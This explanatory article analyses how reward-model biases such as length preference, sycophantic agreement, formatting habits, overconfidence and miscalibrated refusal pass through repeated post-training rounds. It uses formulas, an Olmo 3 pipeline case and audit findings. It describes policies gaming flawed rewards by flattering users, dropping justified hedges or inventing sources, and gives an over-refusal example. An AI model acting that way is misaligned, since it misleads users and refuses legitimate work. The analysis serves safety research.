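# How reward-model flaws carry through successive rounds of language-model post-training

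## How post-training rounds are linked

Pretraining fits a neural network to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a model that can continue a document. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers do this in repeated rounds of collecting data, training or choosing a scorer for the model's answers, and updating the model.

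Each round of post-training usually starts from an earlier model's weights, text or judgments, and sometimes that model comes from another company. If the scoring signal in one round wrongly favored long answers, models trained much later may still write long answers, even after developers have replaced the signal. Most pipelines also include a step in which the model imitates example answers, and it is not obvious whether this step removes or reproduces an inherited habit.

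### The training methods

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of example answers, token by token. The examples may come from people, the developer's earlier models, or a competitor's models. Because SFT includes no examples of answers to avoid, the policy copies the length and layout of the examples as much as their content.

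*Preference data* adds a comparison. It consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a judge prefers, and the judge may be a person or another model. A *reward model* condenses such labels into a score r(x, y) for any single answer. The usual way to train one, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model. There the probability that the judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

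$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The label records which answer won but not why. If longer answers win more often in the data, giving some credit for length lowers the loss, whether or not the judge cared about length. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a single number combines many properties of an answer, some of which correlate with the labels although nobody meant to reward them. A *reward-model flaw* is a systematic preference of this kind for a feature, such as length or flattery, beyond what the feature contributes to the answer's quality.

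Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score answers. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) puts the scores to use. The policy produces answers, or *rollouts*, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. With labels from people, the whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard objective subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint:

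$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price. The penalty guards against *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

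$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Minor flaws in a reward model can change the policy substantially. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.2 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts a 55% win for the longer answer, a bias that an accuracy test would barely detect. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², or about 7.4. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so this calculation gives the direction and limit of the change but does not predict its actual size.

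Many current pipelines use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for one prompt and scores each relative to the group's average. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 16 rollouts per prompt. When all 16 are equally good, any differences in their scores come from the reward model's errors.

Developers can train without a reward model on tasks whose answers can be checked. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RL with verifiable rewards as training in which a deterministic, rule-based checker replaces the reward model. The checker might, for example, compare a number with the known solution. Flattery does not raise the score from such a checker, but the checker cannot grade advice or conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) accordingly describes a separate RLHF stage after the training on verifiable tasks, meant to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction.

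*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses preference data but no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi's derivation turns the formula for the optimal policy around, so that the reward becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Within a pair that term cancels, which leaves a loss that the policy can minimize directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

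This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy as its own reward model. A bias in the labels therefore reaches the policy just as it would through RLHF, but there is no separate reward model to audit.

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, in which the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When the selected answers become SFT data, the method is called rejection sampling. The developer then trains with plain imitation, but the reward model's scores have determined which answers are imitated.

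### Four flaws

If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a complete answer. A reward model with a *length preference* would give a higher score to "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city founded in 1913 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, both of which had hoped for the title." Long answers are often better, so only the extra reward beyond the added value counts as a flaw, which makes the flaw hard to measure.

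Following earlier work, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two main forms of sycophancy: excessive praise of the user, and sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. For example, if a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra and the user objects that it is Sydney, the sycophantic answer is "You're right, I apologize for the mistake. It's Sydney."

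*Formatting habits* are layouts that the question did not call for: "**Quick Answer:** Canberra ✅ **Key Takeaway:** Canberra is the capital!"

*Miscalibrated refusal* means refusing acceptable requests or complying with unacceptable ones. For example, a model might tell a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing," or answer a would-be fraudster with "Sure, here is an email that looks like it comes from your bank." A reward model can cause either error, depending on whether it over-rewards refusal or compliance.

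### An example pipeline: Olmo 3

Many developers release little besides a model's finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, also publishes its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and it promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025. Olmo 3 is therefore a good example of how earlier models are used to train a new one.

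*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two related assistants, Think and Instruct, each available with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Instruct is trained from the model produced by Think's first stage. The post-training datasets are all called Dolci.

| Stage | Starting weights | What other models supply |
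|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Olmo 3 base model | Reasoning and answers from QwQ-32B (Alibaba) and DeepSeek R1; test cases for code from GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT checkpoint | Answers from GPT-4.1; tool-use transcripts from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT checkpoint | Answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B (Alibaba) and a pool of other models; verdicts from GPT-4.1 |
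| Instruct RL | Instruct DPO checkpoint | Scores for chat answers from Qwen3 32B |

Even the base model was trained partly on text written by other assistants. For a late phase of pretraining, the team used Qwen3 32B to rewrite mathematical web pages into a dataset of 5.6 billion tokens, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write reasoning exercises.

The Think SFT stage uses about 2.3 million prompts. For one set of coding problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers per prompt, and the team kept those that passed the tests, a form of rejection sampling. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts, so the model's first examples of when to refuse came from R1. The team then filtered out incomplete reasoning, mentions of other developers, heavy repetition and excessive Chinese text, among other things. None of the filters they list targets flattery or layout.

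Blank and colleagues report that 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the DPO stage match an answer by Qwen3 32B with one by the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model's answer is assumed to be better, without any comparison of the two. The rationale is that a clear contrast in quality teaches more than two good answers do, but the pairs also reflect any other trait that separates large models from small ones. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and the team used the worst answer as the rejected one. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

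Length was a known problem in this data. Ettinger and colleagues write that AI judges tend to prefer longer responses and that larger models produce them. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the other. In a fifth of the pairs built from models of different sizes, it was at least 564 tokens longer. The team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions.

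In the last stage, RL, rules and test cases score the mathematics, code and precise-instruction prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B grades answers to the chat prompts, roughly 50,000 of the 172,000, on a scale from 0 to 1, in some cases against a reference answer. The team left out the KL penalty so that the policy could move more freely, and reported that this did not cause overoptimization. Qwen3 32B also wrote most of the winning answers in half of the preference data, so any quirks it has can enter training twice, through those answers and through its grades.

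### Five routes from one round to the next

The most direct route from one round to the next is **the weights**. Every stage in the table starts from weights that another stage produced. Developers have good reason to work this way, since starting Instruct from the Think checkpoint raised an intermediate 7B model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. The later Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is the same RL run, continued from 750 steps to 2,300. A habit stored in the weights can survive without any example in the new data, and it may last until later training counteracts it. *Reinitialization*, which starts each round from the same early checkpoint, closes this route but discards what the policy has learned since. Wolf and colleagues also consider a compromise, which is to start from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights. They warn that if each round just continues from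 the last, later rounds may be unable to unlearn undesirable behavior.

Closing that route can leave another one open, because **rollouts can return as SFT data**. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents in the physical world. After a first stage of RL, the policy writes four candidate answers per question, and a checker discards those with wrong results. The developers then train the pretraining checkpoint on the remaining text and use the resulting model to start the second stage of RL, so the first RL stage passes on text but no weights. *MintAct* (2026) applies a similar method to software agents. Separate RL specialists for mobile, desktop, web and visual tasks produce about 90,000 action sequences that pass an AI judge, and SFT on these sequences merges the specialists into one model. A check for correct results lets through answers in any style, while an AI judge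 introduces its own biases.

**Preference pairs sampled from the current policy** can also link rounds. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes DPO data that included answers from development versions of the model. In the loop that Wolf and colleagues study, each round samples new pairs from the latest policy, and the developer can discard the older pairs, keep them all or keep a sample. The policy's habits limit what such data can teach. For example, if all its answers are long, the labels cannot show a preference for short ones.

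A developer may also **keep a reward model or judge, or build one from an earlier model**. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, partly on human votes from a public chatbot comparison site. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused its training data and starting model, along with a reward adjustment that favors shorter answers, so corrections as well as flaws can pass from one model to the next. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a new variant of the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model and had it compare every answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. A retained judge passes on a habit indirectly, by applying the same pressure in each round, even to a policy that starts without the habit.

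The last route is **text from another developer's model**, such as the QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 text used to train Olmo 3. The training is ordinary SFT, but the reward signals that shaped the other model, and any flaws in them, may never have been published, so the developer using the text may not know about them.

The five routes need not behave alike. Weights can carry habits that don't appear in any sampled answer, whereas text carries only what is written in it. The effect of SFT also depends on the route. Training on carefully written examples might correct a habit in the weights, but training on an earlier model's answers is how the new model picks up the habit. Replacing a faulty reward model has no effect on the answers it has already selected.

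In practice the routes overlap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model compressed from a 120-billion-parameter parent and small enough to run on a personal machine. The compressed model first learned to match the parent's token probabilities on a data mix that was 70% from the parent's SFT set. It then went through SFT on the parent's data again, with added text from two other models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. RLHF with the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model followed, and then a final compression step that trained on both SFT data and rollouts. If Bolt's answers turned out to be too long, the documentation could not show which of these inputs caused this. Finding out would take experiments that change one input and hold the others fixed.

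## What theory predicts over several rounds

In an idealized model of training, simple algebra gives the rate of a trait after any number of rounds. That rate depends mainly on which policy each round uses as its reference and how the developer selects the SFT text.

### One round of reinforcement learning

The formula given earlier for the optimal policy under a KL penalty takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, left out of the notation, it is

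$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

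The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π\*.

Now suppose the reward consists of a bonus b for answers with some trait, such as opening with a compliment, plus a remainder q(y) for everything else. Every answer with the trait gains an extra factor of e^(b/β). If q has the same distribution among answers with and without the trait, all other factors cancel when we divide one group's probability by the other's, which leaves

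$$\text{log-odds}_{\pi^{*}}(\text{trait}) = \text{log-odds}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{trait}) + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

Bhalla and colleagues make a similar independence assumption when they split a reward into one additive term per concept. This assumption often fails in practice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features such as length and sycophancy correlate with one another and carry some information about quality.

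The exact change without that assumption comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the reference policy shows the trait at rate p, one round changes the rate by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers with and without the trait. The trait therefore grows whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, even with no bonus at all, for instance because complimentary answers also happen to be more detailed. An average of exponentials gives most weight to the highest scores. A few complimentary answers with exceptional scores can thus raise the rate even if such answers score worse on average.

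The size of the bonus matters only relative to β. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. A retrained reward model whose scores are more spread out would strengthen the trait more, and a test of ranking accuracy would not detect the difference.

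### Several rounds of reinforcement learning

If each round starts from the last policy and also uses it as the reference for the KL penalty, the factors multiply:

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

After k rounds the trait's log-odds have risen by k·b/β, as if the developer had run one round with β divided by k. If the developer reinitializes each round and uses the same reward, every round has the same solution, and the shift stays at b/β. The optimum depends on the reference policy, not the starting weights, so a developer who continues from the latest weights but keeps the original SFT checkpoint as the reference would also get a shift of b/β, provided that training reached the optimum.

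Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers open with a compliment and that b/β is log 2, about 0.69, so each round doubles the odds of a compliment. With β at 0.1, a bonus of only 0.07 points is enough to do this. The odds start at 1 to 9, so over five rounds the share of answers that open with a compliment rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. With reinitialization, the share is 18% after every round.

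The constant push produces uneven growth because of the factor p(1−p). The rate climbs 8 percentage points in the first round, 17 in the fourth and 14 in the fifth. A trait that started at 0.1% would reach only 3% after the same five rounds, so a developer who saw little change in the early rounds could wrongly conclude that the reward was neutral.

The formula also predicts that if the developer corrects the reward model after round five, so that b is zero, further rounds leave the log-odds unchanged and the rate stays at 78%. Returning to 10% requires either five rounds with an equal penalty in place of the bonus or reinitializing the model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops a round from increasing a trait. In the notation used here, the correction subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each answer that shows the trait. In the compliment example, this amount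 equals b. The correction holds the trait at the reference policy's rate, so if the reference is the previous round's policy, the trait stays at the rate inherited from that round.

These figures rest on the assumptions that every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy can represent any distribution, b and β stay the same throughout, and the trait is independent of everything else in the reward. The formula doesn't cover runs without a KL penalty, such as the last stage of Olmo 3. In those runs β is zero, so the optimum contains only the highest-scoring answers, and how close the policy gets to it depends on how long the developer trains.

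### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y) over the example answers. If the examples come from a distribution D, this loss equals a constant plus KL(D‖π), so the policy with the lowest loss reproduces D, including the rate of every trait in it. In this idealization, the starting weights make no difference. SFT on examples with compliments in 2% of answers lowers a policy's compliment rate from 78% to 2%, and SFT on examples from the 78% policy raises a fresh model's rate to 78%. A short SFT run would end between the starting rate and the examples' rate.

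If a policy includes compliments in 10% of its answers and is then trained on an unselected sample of those answers, the expected rate stays at 10%. The actual rate varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 3 points for 100. Each round starts from the previous round's rate, so these chance changes accumulate, but on average the rate neither rises nor falls.

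Selection raises the share of answers with a compliment each round. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers contain one, and the developer samples four answers per prompt and keeps one with a compliment whenever there is one. All four lack a compliment with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so 34% of the selected answers have one. After SFT on them, the new policy's rate is also 34%. A second round of the same procedure raises it to 1 − 0.66⁴, or 81%. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) observe in *BOND* that best-of-N selection from a distribution that is itself best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-N² from the original, so two rounds of best-of-4 match one round of best-of-16.

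| Round | RL, reference is last policy | RL, reinitialized | SFT on unselected samples | SFT on best-of-4, selected for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 64% | 18% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% | 10% | over 99.9% |

The last column is an extreme case, since a real reward model mostly scores other things. If the quality scores of the four answers have a standard deviation of one point and a compliment adds 0.2 points, one round of best-of-4 raises the rate from 10% to only about 12%. But if the four answers are equally good, even a tiny bonus decides the outcome, because best-of-N depends only on the ranking. A flaw therefore affects selection most on prompts where the candidates hardly differ in quality.

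Many pipelines use a pass-or-fail filter instead of picking one winner. Each round then multiplies the odds of the trait by the pass rate of answers that have it divided by the pass rate of answers that don't. A judge that passes 60% of complimentary answers and 30% of the others doubles the odds each round, which reproduces the sequence 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% without any reinforcement learning.

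Reinitialization offers less protection here because the habit is in the training text. *CUA-Master* (2026), on software agents that operate a computer, describes a pipeline that restarts SFT from the same base checkpoint in every iteration "to avoid potential optimization drift". Each iteration also adds its new verified action sequences to all the earlier ones. Any habit that the verifier lets through therefore stays in the training set, even though nothing carries over through the weights.

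### Why imitating selected text optimizes a reward

The similarity between filtered SFT and RL is exact for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if it appears among the N samples and the other N−1 all score lower, so, leaving ties aside, the winners follow the distribution

$$\pi_N(y) = N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,U(y)^{N-1} = N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(N-1)\log U(y)}$$

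This distribution has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with log U(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). Sessa and colleagues prove a version that also covers repeated samples and show that SFT on the winners moves the policy toward this distribution. SFT on best-of-4 winners therefore targets the same policy as a round of RLHF with β = 1/3 and the log of each answer's rank as its reward.

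The same formula gives the distance that the policy moves. Among the winners, log U averages −1/N, so the KL divergence from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Earlier papers reported this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, close to the true divergence only when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

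The bound is 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for best-of-4 and 1.84 for best-of-16. Even a small divergence over a whole answer allows a flaw to become much more common. If 10% of the reference's answers contain a compliment, a policy that put one in every answer and otherwise stayed the same would be only log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference. Keeping the policy close to its reference in KL therefore does little to limit a trait that is already fairly common.

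A more general argument covers any filter. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the expected reward of a policy as an average over the reference policy's answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

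The inequality holds because x is at least 1 + log x for any positive x. If R is 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the answers that pass. SFT on filtered data therefore maximizes a lower bound on an RL objective whose reward is the filter. The result requires that the data come from the reference policy, that the trained policy give no probability to answers the reference could never produce, and that rewards not be negative. It does not require the filter to measure quality, so if the judge favors long answers, SFT on the answers it passes is an RL step toward length.

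The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the reference, so one pass of filtered SFT achieves less than full RL would. In a toy problem from Qin and Springenberg, one action always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time. If a policy starts by choosing each equally often, two thirds of its successes come from the better action. Imitating those successes gives a policy that picks the better action 67% of the time, while full optimization would reach 100%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes this limit to the absence of negative examples, which keeps the policy near the distribution that produced the data until the developer samples again. In a multi-round pipeline, the developer does sample again, each time from a policy that has already moved.

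### Theorems on curated retraining

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this loop over unlimited rounds. In each round, the current model produces K candidates, and a person or reward model picks one with probability proportional to e^r, which is a noisier choice than best-of-N. The next model trains only on the picks, without using the reward function or the rejected answers. When K is very large, one round turns the distribution p(y) into one proportional to p(y)e^r(y), so t rounds of imitation are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t.

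For any K of at least 2, they prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that it converges to the maximum as the variance goes to zero. If the first model already gives some probability to top-scoring answers, the loop converges to that model's distribution restricted to those answers. Among equally good answers, only those with a rewarded compliment would remain. The proofs require a fixed reward with an upper bound and a model that can fit any distribution exactly. The limit gives little indication of how fast the loop converges. With two candidates and a bonus of 0.2 points, one round raises the share of answers with a trait from 10% to 10.9%.

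The outcome changes if every round also includes text from a fixed source, such as human writing or the first model's answers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up above its level in the fixed source. But if the curated share of the data is below 1/K, the model stays within a set KL divergence of that source, however many rounds follow. In the compliment example, the rate of compliments settles at about 20% when the data is 20% best-of-4 winners and 80% text from the original model, and at 52% when the shares are equal. Original text therefore limits the amplification but doesn't return the rate to its initial 10%.

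They illustrate the effect with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and 2,500 were selected according to how confident a classifier was about them. The reward did not specify any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix became steadily more unequal. When real images made up two thirds of the training data in each round, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still improved. However, in similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not offset an attacker's manipulation of the selections.

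In practice users also select training data, because they decide which outputs to share and developers later train on what they find online. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models an owner and a public who select in turn. If some answers are ideal for both, all others disappear at an exponential rate. If no answer is ideal for both, the owner's favorites survive and the public only chooses among them. This second result depends on the assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If both selections fully shaped the next model, with many candidates each, the two rewards would add up and the answers with the highest total would win. Users could then cancel a reward model's bonus for compliments if they disliked compliments, but not if they were indifferent to them.

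All of these results assume fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change in response to the model's output, so the preferences themselves may also drift. For example, if a judge came to expect compliments after seeing many of them, its bonus for compliments would grow from round to round.

### Why retraining the reward model may not help

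Developers who collect new preference data each round might expect a retrained reward model to notice that compliments have become excessive. Whether it can depends on the pairs. Let T be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without. The Bradley-Terry loss changes with the bonus b according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\big[1-\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big]\,(T_w - T_l)$$

If both answers open with a compliment, T_w − T_l is zero and the pair has no effect on b. Even if the judge found both openings irritating, the label records only which answer was better. Shapira and colleagues likewise note that when a user holds a false belief, only pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects the user can separate the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers.

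When the developer draws both answers independently from a policy with trait rate p, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1−p). This share is 18% at the start of the worked example, about half in round three and 34% after round five. After ten rounds the trait rate reaches 99%, and fewer than 2% of pairs are mixed. Once every answer has the trait, no pairs are mixed, and more labels of the same kind do not help. DPO has the same limitation because it minimizes the same loss.

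The problem is milder for traits that vary by degree. Even if every answer is long, the two answers in a pair still differ in length, so judges who prefer 400 words to 600 can teach the reward model to prefer the shorter one. But with no 50-word answers to judge, they cannot teach it how one would compare.

Without mixed pairs, the new labels do not determine the bonus b. A reward model that continues from last round's weights can keep the old bonus, while one trained afresh gets whatever bonus its pretrained starting point implies. In either case, the bonus has no effect while every answer has the trait, because it raises all scores equally. But if the developer reinitializes the policy at a 10% rate and trains it with the new reward model, the untested bonus starts to push the rate up again.

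Even a reward model that correctly penalizes compliments can reduce them only if some of the training answers lack them. If a policy includes a compliment 99% of the time, all 16 rollouts for a prompt contain one in about 85% of cases, and those rollouts give GRPO no signal about compliments. At 78%, this happens for only 2% of prompts. The developer can add answers without compliments from outside the current policy, such as those in pairs kept from earlier rounds, answers from another model, or edited versions with the compliment removed.

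## What audits find in reward models

The calculations so far took the bonus b for a trait as given. In practice nobody sets b on purpose, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing a reward model's scores for answers that differ mainly in one feature.

### How an audit isolates a feature

Auditors use *counterfactual pairs* to separate the effect of a feature from that of the content that usually comes with it. A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature and change nothing else. One version might describe three benefits of exercise in a sentence, while the other presents the same three as a numbered list. The average difference in score across such pairs estimates the reward model's bonus for lists.

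The rewriting model may also change other things, such as fluency. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, since both contain the model's incidental changes. As a standard of quality, they used the majority vote of three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

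One audit tested four reward models trained on the same public dataset from the company Skywork. It examined five features of responses: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of response pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

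A test of this kind covers only the features someone thought to include. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a search. A language model reads sampled answers and their scores, then proposes features that high-scoring answers share. Other models write counterfactual pairs for each proposal. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably. A language model then proposes variations on these, and the cycle repeats.

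The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark introduced in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). On that benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of 20 topics, and ten of those biases held up on new prompts. The oddest finding was that triple spaces between words raised an answer's score. A typo in one sampled answer had led the search to try spelling errors and doubled words, but both lowered the score. On questions about politics, triple spacing added an average of 0.41 points during the search, which gives the spaced version a 60% predicted chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

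### Length, layout and confidence

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models. Four are recent and strong: three from Skywork, including Skywork-V2-8B, and one from Ai2. The fifth is an older, smaller model from the OpenAssistant project that scores 26% on RewardBench 2, about the same as guessing.

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems and generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to almost three times that length. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. The OpenAssistant model preferred the correct answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was padded. The four newer models showed the opposite bias. Ai2's, for example, preferred the correct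 answer 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A developer who replaces an old reward model with a new one may therefore reverse the length bias without removing it.

The direction of a reward model's length bias can also depend on the prompt. Skywork-V2-8B gave padded math answers lower scores, but its scores rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.13) across 64 answers to one open-ended prompt. Some of the longer answers may have been better.

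Reward models' layout preferences also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B on seven formatting features and found that it favored only bold text on a broad mix of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether style can outweigh content by presenting correct and incorrect answers in different styles. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), even leading reward models were only 46.6% accurate when style interfered, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

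The preference for confident answers is larger and more consistent. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the rate at which these outscored wrong answers fell by an average of 23 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-V2-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly. It did the same on 98.6% of those it got wrong, where a penalty for hedging is harder to justify.

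Wang and colleagues found a related bias on questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding invented details to an answer raised its score from Skywork-V2-8B by an average of 2.5 points, equivalent to a 93% predicted chance of winning. The judge preferred the answer with invented details in 16% of pairs. Both biases reward an answer for sounding well informed, so a policy could raise its score by dropping a justified "I'm not sure" or by making up a source.

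### Sycophancy, model style and answer order

To test for sycophantic agreement, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model could already answer, and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 sided with the user least often, on 24% of these questions, and OpenAssistant's model did so most often, on 63%. Ai2's model sided with the user on 58%, even though it is far stronger than OpenAssistant's on RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark score gives little assurance about sycophancy.

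In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs, by contrast, people chose the answer that flattered the user more about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar rates, the reward models disagreed with people on about 41% of individual pairs. The chat models tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. This preference matters for pipelines such as Olmo 3's, which use chat models' verdicts. Searches for bias that use a chat model as the standard also cannot detect a bias that the chat model shares.

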